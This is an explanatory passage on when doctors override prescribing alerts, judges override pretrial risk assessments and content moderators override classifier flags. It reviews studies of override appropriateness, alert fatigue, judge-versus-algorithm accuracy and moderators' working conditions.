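Suppose a doctor receives 200 alerts in a month and 10 of them concern real dangers. If the doctor dismisses all 200, 190 of those dismissals (95%) are correct, but the doctor misses all 10 dangers. The table compares this doctor with two others who each dismiss 160 alerts. One picks the 160 at random, and the other reads the alerts and is good at telling real dangers from false alarms.

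| | Dismisses everything | Dismisses 160 at random | Dismisses 160 after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| False alarms dismissed (of 190) | 190 | 152 | 159 |
| Real dangers dismissed (of 10) | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Share of dismissals that were right | 95% | 95% | 99.4% |

The last two doctors have the same override rate, close to the pooled average, but one misses eight dangers and the other misses one. The share of their dismissals that were correct is also very similar. When false alarms are this common, nearly any pattern of dismissal will be right most of the time, so a doctor can score very well on that measure and still give patients almost no protection.

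Checking alerts also takes up doctors' time. If a proper check takes two minutes, 200 checks take six hours and 40 minutes, or 40 minutes for each real danger. That time is well spent if the danger is a fatal bleed, but not if it is mild drowsiness. Doctors who distrust the system because they believe most alerts are irrelevant are correct in this example, but they would be mistaken to conclude that no alert is worth reading.

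Doctors sometimes need to override an alert, which is a problem if a hospital takes away the option. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

### Were the overrides appropriate?

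Many researchers have asked experts to judge whether doctors were right to override alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, and the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts, the share was usually 63.4% or more. For drug interaction alerts, it ranged from 0% to 95%, so widely that the studies can hardly have been measuring the same thing.

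Expert panels often accepted an override if the doctor's stated reason fitted the guidelines. They could therefore judge an override appropriate because the doctor had written "Will monitor as recommended", whether or not any monitoring followed. In the Boston-area practices, experts accepted 338 of 496 overrides (68%), and the researchers then checked those patients' records to see what the doctors had done. Doctors had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the accepted overrides, but did so in only 43. Across all the stated reasons, the records showed the intended action, or evidence supporting the reason, in 214 of the 338 cases. So about 43% of the 496 overrides were both accepted by the experts and supported by the records.

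These figures probably make doctors in general look worse than they are. Of the 1,718 doctors and other prescribers in the practices, the researchers chose the 62 who overrode alerts most often and reviewed eight overrides from each. Most of even these overrides were appropriate. But 37 of the 62 prescribers made at least three inappropriate overrides out of eight. The practices had already reduced false alarms before the study began, so that evidently did not stop prescribers from dismissing valid alerts.

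If 68% of overrides are appropriate, doctors may be choosing carefully which alerts to override, or 68% of all alerts may be irrelevant. Telling which is true requires also judging the alerts that doctors followed.

Park and colleagues did this with 382 alerts from the Seoul emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged only 28 of them (7.3%) relevant to the patient, which is close to the 5% in the worked example. Of the alerts the software logged as overridden, 7.0% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of the others. On these figures, whether a doctor overrode an alert was almost unrelated to whether it was relevant.

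The result changes considerably when re-entered prescriptions count as overrides. Excluding six cases that the panel couldn't decide, doctors overrode 340 of 348 irrelevant alerts (98%) and 15 of 28 relevant ones (54%). Of the alerts they overrode, 4% were relevant, compared with 62% of those they ultimately heeded. The doctors were selective, even though they overrode more than half of the relevant alerts, but an auditor who trusted the log would have concluded that they overrode alerts indiscriminately.

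The 62% may make the doctors' judgment look better than it was. Under the panel's definition, a relevant alert had to suit the patient's condition and to have helped the doctor with the prescription, so an alert that the doctor followed was more likely to count as relevant. Panel members also agreed only moderately about relevance (0.47) and less well about the doctors' responses (0.28), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study left out interaction alerts, and its alerts didn't interrupt the doctor, so doctors may not be as selective with the pop-ups that most of the other research concerns.

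### Do wrong overrides hurt patients?

The clearest evidence linking overrides to harm comes from a study of six intensive care units. Poly and colleagues report that patients had 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This suggests that the experts' judgements of which overrides were appropriate reflect a real difference in risk. But the overrides may not have caused all of the extra harm, because patients whose alerts concern a genuine danger are at higher risk whatever the doctor does. A comparison with similar patients whose doctors heeded the alert would better estimate the effect of overriding it.

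Other studies found much less harm. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care unit* (2017), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a retrospective study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The researchers considered the vast majority of the overrides appropriate and identified seven adverse drug events, which again were more likely after mistaken overrides. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (2017), Wong, Wright and colleagues reviewed 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that doctors should never combine and found no adverse events.

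The first of these low counts may be partly due to the method, since a retrospective study depends on what staff recorded at the time, while the study of six units followed patients prospectively. A count of zero in 43 cases is also compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Most overrides seem to do no detectable harm, and the wrong ones seem distinctly more dangerous, though the size of the danger is still uncertain.

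### What is alert fatigue?

Doctors and researchers usually blame alert fatigue, a decline in appropriate responses caused by frequent or irrelevant alerts. A single override rate can't show such a decline. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined fatigue measurably. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. By that measure, a hospital that halved its alerts could claim to have halved fatigue, even if its doctors dismissed alerts about serious dangers as often as before. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

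Ray and colleagues argue that comparing types of alert would help show whether alert fatigue explains the overrides. Someone worn out by alerts stops distinguishing between them, so override rates should be similar across types, and the most relevant type should have the most inappropriate overrides. If rates differ, doctors are still distinguishing between types, and many inappropriate overrides of one type suggest that doctors misjudge its importance or that it is poorly designed. Their example is a 2014 outpatient study by Karen Nanji and colleagues. Poly and colleagues tabulate that study's figures by alert type.

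| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85.0% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode interaction alerts less often than most other types, yet experts judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. Ray and colleagues infer that doctors may have underestimated these alerts in particular. The right remedy depends on why the doctor overrode the alert. Making alerts more specific, so that fewer appear, should help a doctor who is tired of false alarms. But it may do little for one who wrongly dismisses an interaction alert as trivial, and it could remove warnings that patients need. A clearer statement of how severe the interaction is might help that doctor more.

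The argument is a good warning against treating every high override rate as fatigue, but the pattern of rates is a weak test. Rates could also be similar across alert types because all the types are equally irrelevant, or because doctors distrusted the whole system from the start. Differing rates don't rule out fatigue either, since people can tire of one kind of alert and not another. The kidney alerts in the table are a problem case because their override rate is high, yet very few of the overrides were appropriate. Comparing relevant and irrelevant alerts within each type would be a better test, but it requires expensive chart review that most studies skip.

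They propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, relative to an established baseline and after allowing for other influences such as seasonal workload. They say the measure still needs testing. Its advantage is that it ignores the override rate itself, so a doctor who correctly dismisses 95% of alerts month after month would not count as fatigued. But it would miss anyone whose responses were already poor when the baseline was set, including a new doctor who had learned from colleagues to click through every alert.

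It would also have trouble separating fatigue from distrust. Ray and colleagues list distrust, cognitive overload and desensitisation among the proposed mechanisms by which irrelevant alerts cause fatigue. If that is right, some of what hospitals call fatigue is distrust caused by bad alerts. A doctor may ignore an alert because she is too overloaded to read it or because she doesn't think it is worth reading. Either would produce the same fall in appropriate responses, so researchers would need to measure workload and trust separately.

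### What doctors say about alerts

*Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine qualitative studies of general practitioners (GPs) in Britain, Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway. GPs in four of the studies complained about the number of alerts, and GPs in three doubted their accuracy or relevance. GPs also described pop-ups that blocked access to a patient's notes, and slow computers that made alerts arrive late. One GP, faced with six or seven reminders in a consultation, did not act on one about blood thinners because it would take another five or ten minutes.

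In many of these accounts the GPs were irritated by alerts, but they didn't reject them in principle. In five studies they said that alerts could make care safer, partly by making them think again. One said that even an alert dismissed at once gets a "millisecond" of thought. Another said that alerts could be irritating but also let a doctor relax a little, because there was less to remember.

Fewer studies report explicit distrust. One GP described doctors as "inherently distrustful" of tools without trial evidence and said medical school teaches them to be sceptical. A trial could satisfy that demand for evidence. In two studies, Litchfield found a more lasting cynicism among GPs whom earlier alerts had let down. The number of studies is only a rough guide to how common an attitude is, because the researchers didn't all ask the same questions.

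A few remarks come closer to resentment, and they concern authority and respect as much as accuracy. One GP was frustrated by a system so driven by process that it left the doctor no autonomy. Another complained that new tools often appeared before anyone had been trained. A third described having to choose a response from a list that didn't include the decision they had made, and wondering whether they were being judged "a rubbish doctor".

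Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. The doctors objected to alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at a time, but rarely to the number of alerts alone. Fatigue tended to build up around particular types of alert, which fits poorly with the idea that fatigue should even out override rates across types.

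The interviews also show why a fast dismissal is hard to interpret. Doctors sometimes failed to notice an alert. More often they recognised it from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, which many thought efficient and not tiring. This stops working when different alerts look the same, as allergy and interaction warnings did in some of their systems. Other alerts took so much effort to understand that doctors eventually gave up and clicked through them. The log would record a quick override both when a doctor recognised an alert from experience and when a doctor had given up trying to understand it.

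For some of the doctors, irritation with particular alerts grew into distrust of the system. After many irrelevant warnings, one felt "suspicious of alerts in general" and another spoke of mistrust in the system. Newton and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which poor alerts create negative attitudes, which then shape how doctors treat later alerts. Newcomers could also pick up this hostility from colleagues before having much experience of the alerts. One junior doctor described watching others complain about how annoying the alerts were while clicking through them.

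Other overrides had little to do with attitudes to the alerts. A junior doctor may click through a warning about a drug a senior ordered because the senior made the decision. When a whole team receives the same alert, each member may assume that another will deal with it. Some doctors who were grateful for alerts, or regarded them as part of the job, still dismissed them when a ward round was running late.

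### Does irritation say anything about the alerts?

None of these studies tested whether doctors' resentment is related to the accuracy of their overrides. Litchfield and Newton and colleagues report attitudes but have no data on the same doctors' decisions, and the chart reviews assess only decisions. These studies therefore offer no direct evidence that resentful doctors override alerts badly, or that they override them well.

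The nearest evidence comes from angry comments that some doctors at Partners HealthCare in Boston typed when they overrode certain alerts. A student researcher noticed them, and *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether the anger was deserved. One rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who weren't taking one. A doctor had replied "you are stupid", and others pointed out that the patient was already on one. They were right, but the rule did not count carvedilol as a beta blocker because the drug database filed it under a slightly different class. Another rule called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops.

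The researchers took the 120 rules with at least ten comments, read a sample of the comments on each, and checked the comments against the rule's logic and the patients' records. They found 62 broken rules and 13 that needed improvement. They then tried several ways of ranking the rules to see which placed the faulty ones highest.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
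|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 12 | 50% |
| How often doctors commented | 8 | 49% |
| Share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 16 | 72% |
| Classifier trained on hand-labelled comments | 17 | 74% |

Aaron and colleagues could find faulty alerts by how irritated doctors' comments sounded, but not by how often doctors commented. A simple list of cranky words worked nearly as well as the trained classifier. At least in this hospital, doctors' irritation was partly a response to real faults.

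Because the study analyzed results by rule, it can't show whether irritated doctors overrode alerts more or less accurately than calm ones. Four of the 20 rules with the most irritated comments were sound, and doctors who had lost patience with the system might have dismissed alerts from those rules along with alerts from the faulty ones. The method also works only if doctors write comments. In the two Saudi hospitals described earlier, staff typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of overrides. Partners HealthCare had enough usable comments to start sending them daily to the team that maintains the rules, with the cranky ones highlighted.

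## Do judges improve on risk scores when they override them?

Prescribing software warns doctors after they have made a decision, but judges setting bail usually get the advice first. In many American courts, a risk assessment instrument scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge can override the recommendation. Courts should offer better evidence about overrides than hospitals do, because it doesn't take a panel of experts to establish whether a defendant came back to court. But the evidence has a large gap, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back if released.

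### From a score to a recommendation

Most of these tools are simple. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), most of those in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), describes one from a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool gives points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges. One total, from 0 to 73, predicts missed court dates, and another, from 0 to 30, predicts new arrests. Each total is reduced to a score from 1 to 6, and a table turns the pair of scores into a recommendation. The lowest scores lead to release without conditions, and middle scores lead to release with regular check-ins. A 6 for new arrests leads to a recommendation to detain, whatever the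 other score. This happens in about 16% of cases.

Statistics can produce the score, but someone has to decide how much risk justifies detention. New York City's tool scores people from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to attend court. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) explain in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that a score of 19 or more always brings a recommendation of release without conditions. For scores from 12 to 18, the recommendation can depend on the charge, and it is strictest for violent felonies. People facing those charges are more likely than others to return to court, but the designers assumed that judges would want to be more certain they would return. A judge might therefore override a recommendation because the score seems wrong for the defendant, or because the judge would have set a different cutoff.

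### The missing outcomes

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants, and the judge releases 88 and detains 12. Of the 88 released, 12 miss court or are arrested again, so the tool was wrong about them and the judge didn't catch it. Nobody can know what the 12 detained defendants would have done if released, and the court's records would be the same whether all of them or none of them would have missed court or been arrested again. If all of them would have, the judge caught half of the tool's 24 errors and made no false overrides. If none of them would have, the judge caught no errors and jailed 12 people needlessly.

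Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that we can't assume the 12 would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a reason the tool can't take into account, such as a gang tattoo. Making no assumption leaves a range of answers too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues supposed first that every detained defendant would have behaved and then that none would, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

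### How to compare a judge with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues got around the problem by using the way the court assigns cases. Judges rotate through shifts in a court that runs day and night. A defendant's judge depends on when and where the arrest happened, but among people arrested at about the same time and place, the assignment is close to random. Each judge therefore sees roughly the same mix of defendants. The study covers 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

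If one judge released every defendant whom the tool recommends releasing, that judge's records would show the whole group's misconduct rate, meaning the share who miss court or are arrested again before their case ends. Because the judges see similar defendants, the same rate would apply to other judges' cases. Few judges are that lenient, but many come close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a straight line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants the tool would release and 14.7% for all defendants.

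They then repeated the exercise for a range of stricter and looser cutoffs. Each cutoff implies a release rate, and the line gives the misconduct rate that would have followed if the algorithm had made every decision. Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

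Holding the release rate fixed removes any disagreement about where the cutoff belongs. The effect is zero if a judge detains more people than the tool's designers would but ranks defendants in the same order as the tool. It is positive if the judge releases riskier people than the algorithm would have, and negative if the judge catches risks the algorithm misses. This separates skill from severity, much as d′ separated a reviewer's sensitivity from a tendency to say no.

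### Nine judges in ten did worse

The judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than it would have been if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release, at the same release rates. The judges release about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, so this increase means roughly 20 more people miss court or face a new arrest.

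Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The 90% and 10% figures are the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

A judge can do worse than chance with only moderately bad overrides, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds. At a release rate of about 84%, the algorithm itself beats chance by only about one percentage point (13.8% against 14.7%), because releasing five defendants in six leaves a court little room to choose well. The estimated share of judges who do worse than chance is also rough. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

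The estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm is more certain. Its standard error is 6 points, and it changes little under other methods. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse. But the same margin of error makes the 10% who beat the algorithm uncertain, and the data can't quite rule out that almost no judge does. The data do show that judges differ consistently. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's, the judge's rate in later cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse.

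### What separates strong judges from weak ones

Strong and weak judges override the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar records. A court administrator who looked only at override rates could not tell the two groups apart. Judges counted as "strong" if their estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so that group probably includes some who are not very good.

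To find out why the groups differ, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm uses. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rate. The strong judges did better than their predicted decisions would have, while the weak judges did worse. The difference therefore seems to come from information that the judges have and the algorithm doesn't use.

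Judges in this court generally decide from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could examine much of what the judges saw. The report describes the charges in detail, gives the defendant's address and telephone number, and lists any concerns the pretrial officer noted. Weak judges were more reluctant than strong ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. Weak judges were also more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people whose report listed an aggravating factor such as a threat to others, even though these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, strong judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while weak ones put more on race.

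Weak judges also overreacted to bad news. Judges occasionally hear the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, usually granted by another judge. In the four shifts after such a case, weak judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while strong judges' rates barely changed. Across all judges, the additional people detained were mainly low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not noticeably fall.

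Experience, gender and political party didn't predict which judges were strong, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the strong group. Ordering judges to override the scores less often would probably reduce misconduct overall in this city, but it would also stop the few judges who use additional information well from doing so.

### A court where the tool did worse

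*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found almost the reverse in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial studied the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known tool that there recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. They could calculate it for every case, so they knew how often the judge's decision differed from it even when the judge hadn't seen it.

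| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge more lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All departures | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The random assignment also helps with the missing outcomes, because the two groups of defendants are alike on average and any difference in how often released people misbehave must come from the judge's decisions. This is enough to compare error rates with and without the tool, and to put limits on how the tool would have done alone. Seeing the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crime, especially by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved without bail.

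These results conflict less with the mid-Atlantic study than they seem to. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. A judge can beat an overly strict tool by being more lenient, without being any better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues removed that advantage by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the tool at its existing cutoff. The second comparison is arguably more useful to a county deciding whether to follow its tool, because the county would be adopting the cutoff along with the scores.

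### Do judges have other lawful aims?

A judge who releases a nineteen-year-old with a high risk score may understand the risk but think jail is wrong for someone so young. If the law allows that reasoning, the override isn't a mistake, even if the defendant is later arrested.

The objection has limited force in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. The judges might still care about some kinds of misconduct more than others, so Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, then only new arrests, and then only arrests for violence. The results were similar each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges did not appear to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because more accurate judges also tended to treat white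 and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally. When the researchers analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

Leniency towards any of these groups therefore doesn't easily explain the result. But the tests wouldn't detect a judge who made allowances for defendants with a sick parent at home, since the data don't record such things. Angelova and colleagues accept that a judge with aims outside the law might do worse than the algorithm without misjudging anyone's risk, though the judge would still fall short of the legal mandate.

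Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Ashesh Rambachan on another set of bail decisions. It allowed for a wider range of preferences among judges, so its conclusion is weaker. It estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because 20% is a minimum and counts judges who make systematic mistakes, not judges who do worse than an algorithm. But the 20% figure is safer for anyone who doubts that bail judges care only about misconduct.

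The objection is much stronger in sentencing, because the law lets judges consider punishment and culpability as well as risk. In the early 2000s Virginia introduced a risk assessment meant to divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to it, but found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. A 2019 version of the study reported that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Defendants just under the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just over it, so the recommendation had some influence.

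In many of the departures, judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The tool's introduction raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Full compliance would have raised it by 15, according to the 2019 simulations. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so judges did not want to act on much of the information in the scores.

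Some other departures are much harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. This is partly why racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. An auditor therefore can't assume that a systematic departure from the tool reflects a lawful aim, even in a court where judges have several lawful aims.

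Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail young people, and that earlier bail studies may therefore have exaggerated judges' errors. Their concern is reasonable, but the analysis by age group largely resolves it for the mid-Atlantic city.

### Overriding recommendations to release

State law also tells New York City's bail judges to base their decisions on what will bring the defendant back to court, and it bars them from detaining someone as a danger to the public. Goh and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of defendants.

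| Most serious charge | Judges followed a recommendation to release without conditions | Judges followed a recommendation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 75% |

In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. When they departed from the recommendation in other ways, they mostly imposed supervision. Goh and colleagues think judges give too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score already includes. A judge who starts from the score and then treats the defendant as riskier because of an old warrant has counted the warrant twice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar weakness in the judges studied earlier by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who tended to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the current charge was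 serious.

When the tool recommended release in a violent felony case, judges followed that recommendation for 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. The gap of 17 percentage points fell to 9 after the researchers adjusted for differences in charges, criminal history and other factors.

Goh and colleagues argue that judges should defer to the tool more, partly because 92% of the people it recommended for release on violent felony charges attended every court date. But this figure covers only people released before trial, and judges may have kept those least likely to return in jail. The law is also less clear than Goh and colleagues suggest, because it requires judges to consider several factors, including any history with firearms, whether or not those factors predict attendance. Judges followed a recommendation to release in 48% of violent assault cases but only 11% of firearm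 and weapon cases, and some may have been trying to apply that requirement.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, gives better evidence about whether harsh overrides reduce recidivism. It found that 15% of judges followed less than 40% of recommendations to release, while 22% followed more than 70%. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, but recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more closely.

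The comparison covers everyone assigned to a judge, including people the judge detained, so it avoids the problem of missing outcomes as long as the judges had similar defendants. It suggests that many harsh overrides kept people in jail with little benefit to public safety. It is weaker evidence that the tool made the difference, since a judge who agrees with most recommendations to release may just be lenient. The finding also doesn't cover recommendations to detain, which the mid-Atlantic judges overrode more than half the time.

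### Override rates don't measure distrust

Override data do not measure distrust, so New York's felony overrides don't show that judges there distrust their tool. None of these studies compared how much individual judges trusted a tool with how accurately they overrode it. In Dane County, the judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen them. Showing the judge the recommendations removed fewer than a fifth of these differences, so the rest may be little more than the disagreement expected when a judge and a tool assess the same case independently. Goh and colleagues warn that New York's judges may not have consulted the assessment at all, in which case their 83% agreement with it on misdemeanours doesn't show trust either.

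Judges also change how often they follow a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. This is probably because a bad release harms a judge most during a campaign. A few weeks of greater confidence in the algorithm is a much less likely explanation. A recommendation can also change how much a bad release harms the judge, which is how Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, interprets a rise in lenient bail decisions when the tool recommended leniency.

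Judges can also come to use a tool less over time. According to Esthappan's (2024) summary in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Megan Stevenson's 2018 evaluation of Kentucky found that judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrative support for the tool waned. Virginia's judges also seemed to rely on the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac took this as a sign that the judges did not find the scores useful, which is closer to distrust, but they inferred it from the sentences the judges imposed.

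Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. The judges cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased other pressures on them. They had heavy caseloads, few resources, a legal duty to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and critics ready to blame them for a bad release. A judge who cites a high score when ordering detention may have reached that decision without it. That judge would appear in the court's records to have followed the tool, but may have little faith in it.

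Other research that Esthappan reviews has similar findings. In a 2019 national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, but 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16% regularly made decisions consistent with the recommendations without regularly agreeing with the scores. Judges in one Southern county saw the scores as a form of supervision that devalued their skills, and effectively ignored the scores. This sounds more like resentment than doubt about accuracy, but when these judges departed from a recommendation, the court's records would look the same as if they had studied the score and found it wrong.

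## What do content moderators do with automated decisions?

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a social media platform's rules, never see most of the decisions that software makes, whereas a bail judge can override any of a tool's recommendations before it takes effect. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and attributes over 97% of those removals to automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

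*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual division of work. A classifier, a program that estimates whether a post breaks a rule, scans what users publish. If it flags a post with high confidence, the platform removes the post immediately. Trained moderators review less certain cases and posts that other users have reported, and they decide appeals. They can therefore override the classifier by leaving up a post it flagged or restoring one the platform removed.

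The classifier handles the easy cases without human review, so the moderators' queue contains mostly hard ones. A moderator might correctly reject 40% of the flags in that queue even if the classifier is nearly always right about the posts it removes on its own. A high override rate in this queue therefore doesn't mean the classifier is bad. The German research institute HIIG points out that the cases left for people are often the most distressing as well as the most complex.

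Software also affects what moderators see of each case. It highlights suspect words, transcribes speech and scans images, and it often separates an item from the conversation around it, as Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) explain in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*. "I'm going to kill you" may be a joke between friends playing a video game, but a moderator who sees only that line can't tell.

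### Speed targets and quality scores

Moderators in India routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is about 19 seconds per item without breaks. Platforms also expected at least 95% accuracy, which allows about 75 mistakes a shift.

In *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*, TikTok moderators in London told Wootton-Cane about similar pressure. One said she had at one point had to watch 1,200 videos a day. Software tracked a "utilisation rate" and penalised moderators who didn't move the mouse or touch the screen within a fixed time, whatever was in the video. The moderators said these statistics determined their grades and bonuses, and one said colleagues had stopped taking breaks to get a better grade.

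An accuracy target also depends on what the platform treats as the right answer. Suppose moderators receive 1,000 flagged posts and 100 of the flags are wrong. Most, working fast, uphold all 900 correct flags and 70 of the wrong ones. The table shows how two moderators would score against three standards.

| Standard | Upholds every flag unread | Makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's label | 100% | 90% |
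| The majority of colleagues | 97% | 93% |
| The correct answer | 90% | 100% |

If the target is 95% agreement, a moderator who makes no mistakes misses it whether their decisions are compared with the classifier's label or with the majority, while a moderator who reads nothing meets it in both cases. The perfect moderator would have to uphold 50 flags they knew were wrong to reach 95% agreement with the classifier, and 20 to reach it with the majority.

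Calabrese and colleagues note that data on moderators' performance isn't public, so it is hard to find out how often platforms score people this way. One supervisor in India told a moderator to remove every word on a profile that the software had highlighted in yellow, so the moderator in effect had to treat the software's label as the correct answer.

TikTok had a different arrangement in London, where Content Quality Analysts reviewed the work of outsourced moderators, assessed their performance and trained them. Foxglove, a non-profit that supports tech workers in court, describes the analysts' job in *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*. It is a partisan source on the dispute, but it has little reason to misdescribe this routine work. A trained analyst's score should measure a moderator's accuracy better than agreement with the classifier does, at least if the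 analyst judges the post before seeing the software's label.

A poor standard can also damage the classifier. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) explains that models learn from moderators' decisions. If moderators uphold wrong flags to protect their scores, the next version of the classifier will be trained to treat those flags as correct.

### Why moderators might resent the software

Many moderators have helped to train the systems that are now replacing them. TikTok's striking staff in Germany demanded, "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!" (European Federation of Journalists, *Germany*). The company planned to cut about 165 of its 400 jobs in Berlin, including 150 in trust and safety, the department that moderates content. According to the EU agency Eurofound, TikTok aimed to become more efficient by moving the work to AI or outside contractors (*TikTok, Internal restructuring*,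 2025). Staff struck for a day on 23 July 2025, and the union ver.di organised another warning strike in September. In a statement published by The Left Berlin, the union complained that working conditions at the contractors were much worse (*TikTok refuses to take responsibility*, 2025).

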